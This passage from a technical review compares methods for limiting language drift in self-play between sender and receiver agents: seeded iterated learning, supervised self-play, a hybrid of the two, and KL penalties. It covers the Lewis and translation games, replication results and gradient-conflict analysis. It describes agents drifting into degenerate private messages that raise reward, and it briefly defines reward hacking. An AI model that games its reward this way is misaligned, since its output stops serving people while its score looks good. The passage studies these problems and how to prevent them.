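The main comparison also used different Gumbel temperatures τ, 10 for SIL and 1 for the baselines. In the earlier example with three words, raising τ from 1 to 10 would change the soft weights to 0.35, 0.36 and 0.30. Because these weights are nearly equal, the gradient would poorly reflect the effect of the word the sender actually sent.

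Lu and colleagues then ran all the methods at both temperatures. The baselines did worse on both scores at the higher temperature, while SIL did equally well at either. The temperature difference therefore doesn't explain SIL's advantage, and the result suggests that SIL is less sensitive to gradient quality. That would fit how the algorithm works, since a bad gradient affects the surviving sender only if it changes the teacher's most probable word.

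The comparison is good evidence that SIL works in this game. It is weaker evidence about human language, in which words can have several meanings. Lu and colleagues say it would be premature to draw many conclusions from it.

### How long the teacher should play

SIL's performance depends most clearly on k₁, the number of steps the teacher pair plays before it labels any data. Lu and colleagues varied k₁ and k₂ together in the Lewis game. For each value of k₂, a mid-range k₁ worked best, and both the task score and the language score fell when k₁ was lower or higher.

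The extreme cases help explain why. If k₁ were zero, the teacher would be a copy of the student, and the student would be imitating its own most probable words. It would become more certain of them but learn nothing about the task. If k₁ equalled the length of the whole training run, the single generation would be plain self-play followed by a round of imitation. The labels would then come from a sender that had drifted as much as it would in plain self-play.

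A k₁ only slightly above zero is still too small. Lu and colleagues explain that the imitation phase then keeps interrupting the agents' learning of the game. The teacher may have begun to shift some probability toward a better word, but the greedy labels include that word only if it has become the most probable one. Otherwise the student trains on the old word, and the next teacher has to start again from there. Greedy labels erase small drifts in the same way.

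With a large k₁, the teacher has already drifted when it generates the labels, so the student learns wrong words that have become more likely than the right ones. This directly lowers the language score. It can also lower the task score on held-out objects, because a code that the teacher pair developed on 30 objects may not work for the other 3,100.

So k₁ has to be large enough for useful changes to reach the top of the teacher's ranking but small enough that most harmful ones don't. Such a value may not exist, since it depends on useful changes generally happening faster than harmful ones. That seems plausible when the agents begin with a mostly correct language, because an ambiguous word reduces reward from the start, while a private convention develops only if both agents change together. The range of suitable values was wide in the Lewis game, where Lu and colleagues report good performance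 over a large region of settings.

A value of k₁ that works for one game probably won't be right for another, because how far the teacher moves depends on the learning rate as well as the number of steps. For example, 1,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.0001 are very roughly comparable to 100 steps at 0.001. The translation game used four times as many steps at a tenth of the learning rate. k₂ also matters, because the student needs enough steps to learn from the teacher.

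*Spatial-OPSD* (2026), which studies a different method, also found that the interval between updates has to be neither very short nor very long. In that method, a vision-language model improves its spatial reasoning by learning from a frozen copy of itself. Replacing the copy after every training step made learning unstable until it collapsed. Keeping the same copy throughout stopped improvement from continuing from one round to the next, and replacing it between rounds worked best. The failures in SIL are different, since a short interval slows learning and a long one lets the language drift. The resemblance therefore supports the general idea of training in separate rounds, but it is only weak evidence for how long a round should be.

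### What the method needs

SIL needs a pretrained model, a game with a reward, and enough scenarios to play it. The scenarios must include whatever the reward depends on, but they don't need examples of good messages. In the translation game, for instance, the agents need French sentences with their German translations, but not the intermediate English translations. SIL also needs memory for a second copy of both agents, and more computing time. The settings for the Lewis game add 800 steps of imitation and receiver training to every 1,000 steps of play.

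S2P needs the human data throughout training, and someone has to choose its weight α. SIL needs neither, which is useful if the pretraining data is very large, private or no longer available. But nothing in SIL pulls the agent back toward human text, and *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning* attributes SIL's weakness in modeling human sentences to this.

SIL also needs no measure of language quality in the reward. The remedy Lee and colleagues proposed in 2019 rewards the sender for English that matches a picture and to which a separate language model assigns high probability. This works only if such models exist for the task, and the agents may learn to score well with these models without writing well. Lu and colleagues emphasize that SIL requires no outside knowledge of grammar or meaning, so in principle it can be applied to any game with a message channel.

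A developer who can't measure drift will struggle to choose good values for k₁, k₂ and k₂′. In the Lewis game, the task score on held-out objects would have been a fair substitute for measuring drift, because the poor values of k₁ lowered both the task score and the language score. In a game where drift leaves the task score high, the developer would need some human examples or a separate language model to check the messages, even though neither is used in the training.

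## What did the translation game experiments show?

In the translation game, the agents communicate in English, which has rare words, ambiguity and no simple rule for the correct message. Both remedies prevented most of the drift. Lu and colleagues found that SIL did slightly better than S2P at the task and that the agents' English was about equally good, but a group that later tried to repeat the experiment could not get SIL to work.

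### How the game works

Lee and colleagues designed the translation game to measure drift directly. The sender translates French into English, and the receiver translates that English into German. The receiver trains on the correct German sentence, and the sender's reward is the log-probability that the receiver assigns to it. If the receiver gives the correct German a probability of e⁻¹² after one English message and e⁻⁹ after another, the rewards are −12 and −9. The second message gets the higher reward even if it is nonsense to an English speaker. To measure drift, the researchers compare the sender's messages with human English translations that they hold back.

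Both agents pretrain on IWSLT, a collection of translated TED talks. They then play with Multi30k, a set of 30,000 pictures with captions in English, French and German. Caption words such as "harness" and "lollipop" are rare in TED talks, so the pretrained agents translate captions badly. In Lu and colleagues' runs, the sender scored 29.39 BLEU against the English captions. The receiver scored 20.12 in German when it translated English captions written by people, but only 15.68 when it translated the sender's English. Some change in the sender's English during self-play is therefore desirable, because it still has to learn the vocabulary of captions.

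The agents are small recurrent networks with 256 units per layer. They write in subword pieces, which they can combine into rare words but also into strings that aren't words.

Lu and colleagues track four scores. German BLEU measures task performance. English BLEU, the main language score, compares the sender's messages with the human captions. NLL, computed with a separate language model trained on picture captions, measures fluency. The fourth score measures meaning by how often a separate network picks the right picture out of 20 based on the English message. Guessing would succeed 5% of the time.

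BLEU counts matching single words and sequences of two, three and four words. It penalizes translations that are too short, and extra words also lower the score because they match nothing.

### Rewards for fluency and for matching the picture

Lee and colleagues trained the sender with REINFORCE and averaged each result over three runs. They also limited each English message to the length of the French sentence, because training did not encourage the sender to stop and it tended to repeat the same word.

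| Training | German BLEU | English BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 16.30 | 27.18 |
| Only the receiver trains | 22.37 | 27.18 |
| Plain self-play | 24.51 | 12.38 |
| Reward for matching the picture added | 26.23 | 14.20 |
| Reward for fluency added | 27.67 | 23.60 |
| Both rewards added | 28.08 | 24.75 |
| One network translating French to German directly | 30.73 | none |

Plain self-play raised German BLEU by 8 points but lowered English BLEU by nearly 15. In one example, the caption describes an old man in a black jacket looking at a table. The sender's English left out the word "man" and read "a old teaching black watching on the table", followed by "table" five more times. The receiver still produced a correct German sentence about an older man in black looking at the table, though it changed his jacket to a shirt.

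The fluency reward, which is the log-probability of the message under a language model, recovered most of the lost English BLEU. But Lee and colleagues found that senders trained with this reward wrote far too many quotation marks, which are common in the language model's training text and rare in captions.

The picture reward comes from a network that scores how well a message fits the image. On its own, it improved the English very little. Combined with the fluency reward, it added 1.1 to 2.0 points of English BLEU, depending on which text the language model had trained on. Lee and colleagues report that this gain was statistically significant in every case, but their test compared individual sentences from one typical run of each method. It therefore doesn't account for differences between runs, which were often as large as the gain.

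Both extra rewards also improved the German, which is surprising because constraining the message might be expected to make the task harder. Lee and colleagues suggest that the two rewards narrow the sender's search to messages that are fluent and fit the picture. The language model can also give the sender information the sender lacks. When the language model was trained only on MS COCO picture captions, English BLEU reached 26.24 with both rewards, less than a point below the pretrained model, and German BLEU reached 27.86. The row with both rewards in the table uses a language model trained on both captions and Wikipedia text, which gave slightly better German and worse English. Lu and colleagues quote that row for comparison, which understates how well this remedy can protect English.

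### SIL and S2P on the same game

Lu and colleagues used the same datasets and network sizes but replaced REINFORCE with the Gumbel estimator. Neither SIL nor S2P used the pictures or the caption language model in training. In S2P, the sender continued training on the French and English versions of the TED talks, and the receiver on the English and German versions. The scores are averages over five runs.

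| Method | German BLEU | English BLEU | NLL (lower is better) | Picture retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 15.68 | 29.39 | 2.49 | 21.9% |
| Fixed sender | 22.02 | 29.39 | 2.49 | 21.9% |
| Plain self-play | 27.11 | 14.5 | 5.33 | 9.7% |
| Plain self-play, capped length | 26.94 | 23.41 | 5.04 | 18.9% |
| S2P, α = 0.1 | 27.43 | 19.16 | 4.05 | 13.6% |
| S2P, α = 1 | 27.35 | 29.73 | 2.59 | 23.7% |
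| S2P, α = 5 | 24.64 | 30.84 | 2.51 | 23.5% |
| SIL | 28.29 | 29.4 | 2.15 | 21.7% |

With a fixed sender, the receiver learns to cope with the sender's mistakes, which raises German BLEU by about 6 points. Letting the sender learn as well adds another 5 points, but in plain self-play it also halves English BLEU.

Part of that loss is less serious than it looks, because plain self-play often produced a reasonable sentence followed by a row of full stops. For a caption about men in blue uniforms on a bus, S2P and plain self-play wrote the same eight words, but S2P ended with one full stop and plain self-play with seven. Seven of S2P's nine tokens match the human caption (78%), compared with 7 of 15 for plain self-play (47%). The extra full stops probably explain why capping the length recovered 9 of the 15 lost points. The capped sender's NLL was still about twice that of the pretrained model,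 so its remaining words were far from normal English.

The cap was much less effective for Lee and colleagues, whose plain self-play lost 15 points of English BLEU even with capped messages. They used a different gradient estimator and an initial learning rate 100 times higher. Either difference could affect how much the sender changes, so drift in this game depends a lot on training settings as well as on the reward.

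### What the S2P weight does

Lu and colleagues conclude from their sweep that S2P has an inherent trade-off, in which a low weight α on the human examples favors task performance and a high weight favors language quality.

The table only partly supports this. Between α = 0.1 and α = 1, English BLEU rises by 10.6 points and German BLEU falls by 0.08, which is less than the variation between runs. S2P at α = 1 also does slightly better in German than plain self-play. The human examples therefore protected the English without measurably hurting task performance. The trade-off appears above α = 1, where raising α to 5 adds 1.1 points of English BLEU but lowers German BLEU by 2.7. The sweep tested only three widely spaced weights, so it may well have missed the best value.

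Lu and colleagues suggest that S2P is limited by its fixed set of human examples. This is plausible here, because TED talks contain little of the vocabulary used in photo captions. Training on them preserves the sender's English but doesn't teach it that vocabulary, and giving this training a high weight makes the vocabulary harder to learn from the game.

### How far ahead SIL was

The fairest comparison is between SIL and S2P at α = 1. SIL is ahead by 0.94 points of German BLEU, about five times the standard deviation between runs, and its NLL is 17% lower. S2P is ahead by 0.33 points of English BLEU, which is too small to mean much, and by 2 percentage points in picture retrieval.

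SIL improved on the task and in fluency but lost slightly on meaning. Lu and colleagues note that SIL's retrieval score stayed flat while S2P did slightly better at preserving meaning. Retrieval is a crude measure, though. Even with the pretrained model's messages, the network finds the right picture only about one time in five, and without a score for the human captions, there is no way to tell how high a good message would score.

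SIL's 0.44 lead in NLL, the fluency measure, could reflect better grammar, a more caption-like style or less specific wording, and the NLL can't distinguish these. The language model used to compute it was trained on picture captions, so sentences that resemble captions score better. S2P keeps training on TED talks, which may pull its style away from captions even when its grammar is fine. Bland sentences made of common words also score well.

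With SIL, the sender and receiver together gain more than 12 points of German BLEU, even though the sender's English BLEU is the same as the pretrained sender's. A receiver can achieve half of that gain by adapting to a fixed sender. The rest must come from changes in the English that don't affect its overlap with the human captions. Some words may have improved enough to offset new errors in others, or the new wording may suit this particular receiver.

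### When the scores were taken

For each run, the table gives the scores at the point in training where German BLEU was highest. This is a reasonable rule, since a developer with no English references would probably choose a model the same way, but it leaves out what happens later in training. *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning* reports that when training on the same game runs for 200,000 steps, S2P's English collapses after about 150,000.

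The 2020 paper's text also differs from its table in several places. In the text, English BLEU falls by 10.2 points in plain self-play, but in the table it falls by 14.9. The text gives the fixed-sender gain in German BLEU as 5.3 points, against 6.3 in the table, and SIL's improvement in NLL as 11%, against 14%. The table's fall for S2P at α = 0.1 is also 10.2, so that number may be a copying error, though the text may instead contain numbers from older runs. The appendix gives the Gumbel temperature as 5 in one place and 0.5 in another.

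This makes small differences between rows harder to trust, including SIL's lead over S2P at α = 1. It doesn't change the order of the methods, since plain self-play drifts badly on either figure.

### What the messages looked like

Lu and colleagues print English messages from each method for the same captions. They chose the examples in the main paper by hand, and a longer list in the appendix includes these three:

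| Source | Caption 1 | Caption 2 | Caption 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | a man in a harness climbing a rock wall | the skiers are in front of the lodge | a young girl standing in a grassy field |
| Pretrained model | a man named after a rock man | the health are in front of the bed | a girl standing in a meadow |
| Plain self-play | a man thththththththdeacdeaacc. of th. | the ththare ahead the thth. | a young girl standing in a gmeadow |
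| S2P | a man 's being a kind of a kind of a kind | the health are front of the whole | a young girl standing in a meadow |
| SIL | a man that the datawall of the datad. | the dataare are ahead of the datad. | a young girl standing in a meadow |

All the methods translate the third caption well, apart from one stray letter in plain self-play's output. Plain self-play produces nonsensical strings of word pieces when the sender has to translate something it never learned, such as a harness or a ski lodge. In the main paper's examples, it describes two boxers as "cfighting in a acacgame".

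The S2P sender seems to use "kind" as a stock word for whatever it can't translate, and the SIL sender seems to use "data" or "datad". A man cooking burgers on a grill is "doing the kind" in S2P's output and "doing the datad" in SIL's. These words would be private conventions if the receivers had learned to interpret them in some special way, but readers can't tell from the published samples, which don't include the German.

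This change barely affects English BLEU, because the pretrained model also got these words wrong and BLEU counts all wrong words the same. A human reader would probably notice that "datad", unlike "health", is not an English word.

Smaller errors are also easy to miss. For a caption about a woman playing "her violin", the pretrained model wrote "her", but plain self-play, S2P and SIL all wrote "his". The French word *son* can mean either, and both sentences are grammatical.

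### What people preferred

Lu and colleagues asked 22 people to compare pairs of English captions. The captions in each pair came from two of five sources: the pretrained model, plain self-play, S2P, SIL and the human caption. In one task, which tests meaning as well as grammar, people also saw the French sentence and chose the better translation (315 judgments). In the other, which mostly tests grammar, they saw only the English and chose the better sentence (638 judgments).

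The p-values in the table give the probability of a result at least this lopsided if people had no real preference.

| Comparison | French shown | English only |
|---|---|---|
| SIL preferred to S2P | 63% (p = 0.15) | 62% (p = 0.06) |
| SIL preferred to pretrained model | 60% (p = 0.21) | 41% (p = 0.08) |
| S2P preferred to pretrained model | 60% (p = 0.18) | 31% (p < 0.01) |
| Human caption preferred to SIL | 77% (p < 0.01) | 98% (p < 0.01) |
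| Human caption preferred to S2P | 79% (p < 0.01) | 95% (p < 0.01) |

People clearly preferred the other models to plain self-play, which won at most a quarter of its comparisons with any of them. It never beat a human caption when people could see the French text.

The study did not establish whether people prefer SIL or S2P. People chose SIL somewhat more often in both tasks, so a small real preference is plausible, but Lu and colleagues call their ranking inconclusive. The samples were too small to confirm a difference of this size. The five sources form ten possible pairings, so each pairing received about 32 judgments with the French shown and 64 without. With 32 judgments, one method has to win about 22, or 69%, for chance to be an unlikely explanation.

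When people saw only the English, they preferred the pretrained model's sentences to S2P's by a clear margin, although S2P had the higher English BLEU. They also leaned toward the pretrained model over SIL, although SIL had the better NLL. People probably favored the pretrained model because it writes real words in a sensible order even when the translation is wrong, as in "a man named after a rock man". When people also saw the French, their preferences moved toward S2P and SIL, which fits the idea that self-play improved the translations at some cost to the English. That shift is uncertain, because none of the comparisons among the three models was significant in that setting.

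### An attempt to repeat the result

Noukhovitch, Lavoie and colleagues (2023), in *Language Model Alignment with Elastic Reset*, used the translation game to test a different remedy, which periodically resets the model toward its earlier weights. They also re-ran the older methods, first with recurrent networks like those of 2020 and the training settings of Lu and colleagues, and then with transformers, the architecture behind current language models. These are the resulting scores, with German BLEU first and English BLEU second:

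| Method | Recurrent networks | Transformers |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 18.0 / 32.6 | 23.8 / 36.2 |
| Fixed sender | 25.1 / 32.6 | 30.8 / 36.3 |
| Plain self-play | 30.3 / 30.0 | 33.2 / 29.6 |
| S2P | 28.5 / 32.9 | 32.2 / 35.2 |
| SIL | 24.3 / 27.7 | 28.2 / 27.3 |

SIL did worse than keeping the sender fixed, in both languages and with both kinds of network. Noukhovitch and colleagues worked on the problem with the SIL researchers for many months without resolving it. They couldn't reproduce the step SIL depends on, in which the student becomes better than the teacher it imitates, and they believe the pretrained models are the cause. Their models were stronger to begin with than those in the 2020 experiments. On TED talks, their recurrent sender scored 38.5 BLEU, compared with 32.2 in 2020, but the gap is approximate because the two groups computed BLEU differently.

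Much as in 2020, S2P kept the English close to the pretrained level but scored one or two German BLEU points lower than plain self-play.

Plain self-play drifted far less in these recurrent runs, losing 2.6 points of English BLEU instead of 14.9. Noukhovitch and colleagues argue that the earlier experiments kept training long after the German had stopped improving, so the English kept getting worse for no benefit. They chose settings under which each method levels off near the end of its run. If they are right, a careful developer would see less damage from plain self-play than the 2020 table shows, and a remedy would have less to repair.

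A shorter run could hurt SIL, because it uses some of its steps for imitation, but that wouldn't explain why its English was worse than plain self-play's. Both papers in which SIL succeeds at this game come from the same five researchers, so the evidence for S2P here is stronger than the evidence for SIL, even though SIL scores better in the 2020 table.

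## Why does supervised self-play collapse late in training, and does combining the methods help?

The translation scores in the previous section come from the point in each run where German BLEU peaked. In *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning*, a follow-up from November 2020, the same five researchers trained each method for 200,000 steps and tracked the scores throughout, again averaging over five runs. Each remedy had a weakness, and the researchers combined the two methods into a hybrid meant to avoid both weaknesses.

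### What goes wrong in a long run

S2P's English BLEU held up for about 150,000 steps and then fell abruptly. The researchers call this collapse reproducible. SIL's English did not collapse.

How much the collapse matters depends on how long a developer needs to train. In the earlier experiments, S2P at α = 1 still had good English when its German score peaked, so the collapse probably comes after further training has stopped helping the task. Noukhovitch and colleagues, who ended their runs at about that point, also saw S2P keep its English. A developer who stops there may avoid the collapse, but one who trains for longer without English references to check the messages could easily miss it.

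SIL does poorly on RealNLL, the negative log-likelihood that the sender assigns to the human English translation of a caption, given the French. The NLL used so far is instead computed by an outside language model on the sender's own messages. Lower is better for both. A sender that wrote the same fluent sentence for every caption would have a good NLL but a very poor RealNLL.

SIL's RealNLL was much higher than S2P's, which the researchers attribute to SIL never reusing human data after pretraining. The teacher's greedy labels probably contribute too. Suppose people translate a French word as "kid" 60% of the time and "child" 40% of the time, and the pretrained sender assigns the same probabilities. Its average NLL on that word is 0.67. The teacher always picks "kid", so after several rounds of imitation the student might give "kid" 0.95 and "child" 0.05. Its most probable translation is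 still "kid", so its English BLEU wouldn't change, but its average NLL would rise to 1.23.

RealNLL also doesn't measure how the sender continues after its own mistakes, because it scores each word given the human words before it. This may explain why S2P can have the best RealNLL even though its English messages collapse.

### The proposed cause

The researchers first tried increasing α, the weight on the human examples. According to their main text, this lowered the task score and only delayed the collapse, though the caption of the corresponding plot says a larger α "might delay or remove" it.

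They then proposed that the collapse comes from a mismatch between S2P's human examples, which are TED talks, and the game's picture captions, whose word frequencies are quite different. The two losses could therefore push the sender's parameters in different directions. To check, they measured the cosine similarity between the gradient of the game loss and the gradient of the human-example loss:

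cos = (g_game · g_human) / (|g_game| |g_human|)

It is 1 if the two gradients point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular, and −1 if they are opposite.

For most of S2P training, the cosine oscillated around zero, then began to trend negative when English BLEU collapsed. The hybrid method did not collapse, and its cosine showed no such trend.

These gradient plots use α = 0.5 and α = 0.7, not the best-scoring weight for S2P. The appendix gives that weight as α = 1, although the listed sweep stops at 0.7. The researchers report that similar values of α behave identically.

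### Is the conflict a cause or a symptom?

The evidence is a correlation in time. The researchers say they don't know how conflicting gradients would trigger drift, but they think the results favor their hypothesis.

A negative cosine is not enough to do damage. With plain gradient descent and a small step, S2P moves the parameters in the direction −(g_game + α · g_human). This raises the loss on the human examples only if

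cos < −α · |g_human| / |g_game|

With α = 0.5 and gradients of equal length, the cosine has to fall below −0.5. If the game gradient is ten times as long, it only has to fall below −0.05. The relative sizes of the gradients therefore matter as much as the angle between them, but the S2P experiments report only the angle. *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (2020), which the researchers cite in support of their explanation, similarly describes the harmful case as a combination of conflicting gradients, a large difference in their size, and high curvature (gradients that change quickly as the parameters move).

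The formula also explains why raising α might delay a collapse, since a larger α lowers the cosine at which damage begins. But the condition concerns the loss on TED talks, while English BLEU measures translations of captions, so the sender's English could get worse on captions without getting worse on TED talks.

There is also a reason to expect a negative cosine late in training even if it causes no harm. After pretraining, the sender is close to a minimum of the human-example loss, so that loss has only a small gradient. If self-play then pulls the sender away, the human-example gradient starts to pull it back, against the game. When the summed loss reaches a minimum, the two pulls cancel exactly:

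g_game = −α · g_human

At a stable compromise between two goals, the cosine between their gradients is −1 unless both gradients are zero. Opposing gradients can therefore occur at a stable compromise as well as during drift. Drift from any cause would tend to turn the cosine negative, so seeing drift and a negative cosine together can't show which came first.

The mismatch between TED talks and captions is also present from the first step, so it can't by itself explain why the English collapses after 150,000 steps. Perhaps the sender first learns whatever improves the game without worsening its fit to the human examples, and after that can raise the reward only by departing from human English. This would fit the timing, but the researchers didn't test it. They also report no run in which the human examples resembled the captions, which would have tested the effect of the mismatch directly.

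Overfitting is another possible cause. Lu and colleagues suggested it to explain S2P's late instability in the Lewis game. It is less likely in the translation game, which has far more human data, but S2P shows similar instability there.

Results from other kinds of multi-task training are also a reason to be cautious about treating the cosine as the cause of the collapse. *Scalarization for Multi-Task and Multi-Domain Learning at Scale* (2023) counted the pairs of tasks whose gradients had a negative cosine in each epoch, and found that the presence or absence of such conflict did not correlate well with model performance.

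### Later evidence from language models

Developers of large language models face a similar problem when they train on written examples and reward at the same time, and several have measured the conflict.

In *Decouple before Integration*, Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2026) trained the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-Math-7B jointly on worked examples and on reward for correct answers. The gradient conflict ratio averaged 0.505 over 100 steps and stayed between 0.499 and 0.513. They conclude that the conflict persists. But two unrelated gradients would also conflict about half the time, whether one counts parameters with opposite signs or batches with a negative cosine. So a ratio of 0.5 looks more like the early phase of S2P, when the cosine hovered around zero and the English was still good.

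The same applies to a finding by Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) in *CORD*. They trained agents both to earn reward and to match a teacher, and in one log from an online-shopping task the gradients of the two objectives had negative cosine similarity in 48.2% of batches.

A cosine near zero is also weak evidence that two losses are compatible. *GRRR* (2026) notes, in a comparison of weight changes, that random high-dimensional vectors are nearly perpendicular. The sender in the translation game has over six million parameters in its word embeddings alone, and two random vectors with that many dimensions would typically have a cosine within about 0.001 of zero. Real gradients are less random, but a sustained negative trend is still much more informative than a value near zero.

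*GRRR* also found that supervised and reward training change the weights in more similar ways when each starts from the same base model than when reward training follows supervised training. In the second case, the changes were nearly perpendicular or weakly opposed. S2P's agents also start from supervised training, so pretraining may already have taught them much of what the two signals have in common.

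Yu and colleagues went beyond measurement and intervened. Whenever the two gradients conflicted, they kept the reward gradient a intact and removed from the teacher gradient b the part that opposed it:

b′ = b − (a · b / |a|²) · a

For example, if a = (1, 0) and b = (−0.5, 1), then b′ = (0, 1), which has no component opposing a. They added this step to three existing training recipes for a 3-billion-parameter model. On household tasks, success rose from 76.4% to 77.9%, from 65.0% to 80.9% and from 73.8% to 77.7% with the three recipes. On the shopping task, success rose by 3.6 and 3.9 percentage points with two recipes and fell by 0.3 with the third. Each result comes from a single training run, so the smaller gains could be noise.

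This is the best evidence here that conflict can do harm, because changing the conflict changed the outcome. But Yu and colleagues protected the reward and measured task success, and their teacher was a copy of the model with extra instructions in its context, not human text. The matching test for S2P would protect the gradient that comes from the human examples, remove the part of the game gradient that opposes it, and check whether the English still collapses. The S2P researchers did not try this.

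*SuperRL* (2025) gives the mismatch idea some support. It reports that adding a fixed set of expert answers directly to reward training slowed learning and lowered scores on every benchmark, and suggests this happened because the expert answers differ too much from what the model itself would write. However, this mismatch is different from the one between TED talks and captions, and the damage was to task performance rather than language.

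*Towards a Unified View of Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) takes the opposite position. It derives supervised and reward training from a single objective, which combines a high reward with staying close to a set of demonstrations, and concludes that one loss can combine both "without intrinsic conflict". The derivation justifies adding the two losses, but their gradients could still oppose each other at a particular point in training, and S2P's summed loss is also a single objective.

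### The hybrid

Supervised seeded iterated learning (SSIL) differs from SIL only in that the teacher, while playing the game, trains on the S2P loss instead of the game loss alone. The student then imitates the teacher's messages, as in SIL.

In the table, L_imitation is the cross-entropy loss on the teacher's messages.

| Method | Loss for the sender that plays the game | Loss for the sender that is kept |
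|---|---|---|
| Plain self-play | L_interactive | Same sender |
| S2P | L_interactive + α · L_human | Same sender |
| SIL | L_interactive (teacher) | L_imitation (student) |
| SSIL | L_interactive + α · L_human (teacher) | L_imitation (student) |

The student sender trains on neither the game nor the human examples, so it never receives conflicting gradients from them. Its only loss is computed on messages from the teacher. The teacher does train on both, so its gradients can conflict, but only for a few thousand steps (the researchers tried 3,000 and 4,000) before the student takes over. Because the teacher's labels are greedy, the smaller effects of any conflict don't reach the student.

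The human examples still reach the student indirectly. They keep the teacher's messages closer to human English, and the student learns from those messages.

| Method | German BLEU | English BLEU in the long run | RealNLL | Hours for 200,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain self-play | Rises | Drifts badly | Poor | 17 |
| S2P | Similar to SIL and SSIL | Collapses after about 150,000 steps | Best | 24 |
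| SIL | Similar to S2P and SSIL | No collapse | Much worse than S2P | 18 |
| SSIL | Similar to S2P and SIL | Highest at the end | Between SIL and S2P | 24 |

SSIL avoided the collapse without losing task performance, and its messages had a better NLL under the outside language model. SSIL reduced SIL's weakness on RealNLL but didn't remove it. This is consistent with greedy labels being part of the problem, because SSIL's student still learns from them and never directly sees the variety in human translations.

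In training runs mostly on Nvidia P100 GPUs, plain self-play took 17 hours. SIL's extra phases added only about an hour, while S2P's supervised updates on human examples added seven. SSIL took as long as S2P, so a developer who already uses S2P would need more memory but no more training time to switch. Switching from SIL to SSIL takes a third more time and requires keeping the human data.

SSIL's stable English doesn't show what causes S2P's collapse. Unlike S2P, SSIL replaces the sender's long run of mixed training with repeated imitation, and its best α was 0.5 instead of 1. Imitation may filter out drift whatever its cause, and plain SIL, which has no human-example gradient to cause a conflict, did not collapse either. SSIL also depends on an imitation step that Noukhovitch and colleagues could not get to work with stronger pretrained models. They tested SIL and not the hybrid, but their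 difficulty gives reason to doubt that SSIL would transfer easily to other models.

### Mixing human examples into the imitation data

In a variant called MixData, the teacher trains on the game alone, and the researchers add some of the human pretraining data to its messages before the student imitates them. Because the student sees human English directly, MixData might be expected to improve the student's RealNLL more than SSIL does.

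MixData was unstable. Its results depended heavily on the proportion of human data. It needed a lot of tuning to come close to SSIL, and even its best configuration did worse.

The researchers explain this with the linguist Simon Kirby's work on iterated learning. A learner who sees a limited sample of a language tends to pick up its regular patterns and lose its irregularities, and SIL relies on this to remove drift. If the sample mixes two kinds of English, TED talks and the teacher's captions, the student has no single set of patterns to pick up and may not lose the irregularities.

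A simpler explanation is that the student has only a few hundred imitation steps per generation, and any human examples in those steps leave less room for the teacher's messages. The student sender improves at the game only by imitating those messages. The mixing proportion would also be hard to set, because the student would learn little about the task with too many human examples, and too few would have little effect. The experiments don't distinguish between the two explanations.

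## How do these methods compare with a KL penalty?

Developers of large language models usually limit drift with a KL penalty, which penalizes the agent for moving its output distribution away from that of a reference model, normally a frozen copy of the pretrained model. Noukhovitch and colleagues call this the standard and by far the most popular method. *Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges* (2025) describes it as the most common defence against reward hacking, where a model raises its measured reward through shortcuts while its true performance gets worse. S2P is closely related because its loss on human examples is also a KL penalty, but in the opposite direction.

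### What each direction penalises

Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Let P be the agent's distribution over messages m, and Q the human one:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(m) log( P(m) / Q(m) )

KL(P‖Q) is the average, over the messages the agent sends, of the log of how much more probable each message is for the agent than for people. KL(Q‖P) averages over the messages people send instead, with the probability ratio reversed. Both are zero when the distributions are identical, but otherwise they usually differ.

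Suppose people express a meaning with one word 90% of the time and a rarer word 10% of the time, so Q = (0.9, 0.1).

| Agent | P | KL(P‖Q) | KL(Q‖P) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses both words as people do | (0.9, 0.1) | 0 | 0 |
| Uses only the common word | (1, 0) | 0.105 | Infinite |
| Uses both words equally often | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.511 | 0.368 |

The agent that uses only the common word has a small KL(P‖Q) because it never says anything odd, but its KL(Q‖P) is infinite because it gives zero probability to a word that people do use. The agent that uses both words equally often has the larger KL(P‖Q), since half of its messages contain a word that people seldom choose. Roughly, KL(P‖Q) penalises an agent for saying things that people wouldn't say, while KL(Q‖P) penalises it for being unable to say things that they would.

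RealNLL, on which SIL did poorly, reflects the second direction. In the earlier example of "kid" and "child", the 0.56 rise in the student's average NLL equals KL(Q‖P).

Researchers call KL(Q‖P) the forward direction and KL(P‖Q) the reverse. The common penalty uses the reverse direction, but Sullivan and Koller, who prove that limiting drift limits reward, define drift as the forward divergence from human language. By their definition, a model that nearly always picks the most common human phrasing can have drifted far, even though its reverse penalty would be small.

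### Where S2P and SIL fit

Lu and colleagues point out that minimising each direction gives a familiar training method. The forward direction splits into two sums:

KL(Q‖P) = Σ Q(m) log Q(m) − Σ Q(m) log P(m)

The first sum depends only on Q, the distribution of human messages, so training the agent can't change it. The second, with its minus sign, is the agent's average NLL on human messages, which is the cross-entropy loss L_human. The S2P loss, L_interactive + α · L_human, is therefore self-play with a forward KL penalty of weight α. S2P needs human messages to estimate the second sum, but it doesn't need a reference model of Q.

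The reverse direction splits differently:

KL(P‖Q) = −Σ P(m) log Q(m) − H(P)

H(P) is the entropy of the agent's distribution, which is higher when the agent spreads its probability over more messages. Minimizing KL(P‖Q) thus combines the fluency reward of Lee and colleagues, which rewards messages that are probable under Q, with a bonus for varied output. In the example above, the fluency reward alone favors the agent that uses only the common word, which scores −0.105 against −0.325 for the agent that matches people. The entropy bonus reverses this order, because it adds 0.325 to the score of the agent that matches people, raising it to 0, and leaves the other agent's score at −0.105.

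SIL fits neither form of KL penalty. Its teacher trains with no penalty, and its student minimises cross-entropy on messages that change every generation, so the algorithm has no fixed distribution Q. SSIL does include a forward penalty, because its teacher trains on the S2P loss.

The choice of Q also determines which mistakes a method discourages the sender from correcting. In the Lewis game, the pretrained sender gets about a third of its words wrong. A KL penalty measured against that sender would penalize corrections to those words, whereas S2P's penalty depends only on the human examples, and SIL has no penalty.

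### Lu and colleagues' test

Lu and colleagues tested the reverse penalty in the translation game. They added β · KL(P‖Q), with β = 0.1, to the plain self-play loss and again trained the sender through the Gumbel estimator. Q was a language model trained on MS COCO image captions.

Adding a KL penalty to self-play gave worse task and language scores than plain self-play. The researchers blamed the penalty's entropy bonus, which encourages the sender to explore, and reran the experiment without it. With only the fluency reward left, self-play beat plain self-play on both scores but still drifted more than SIL.

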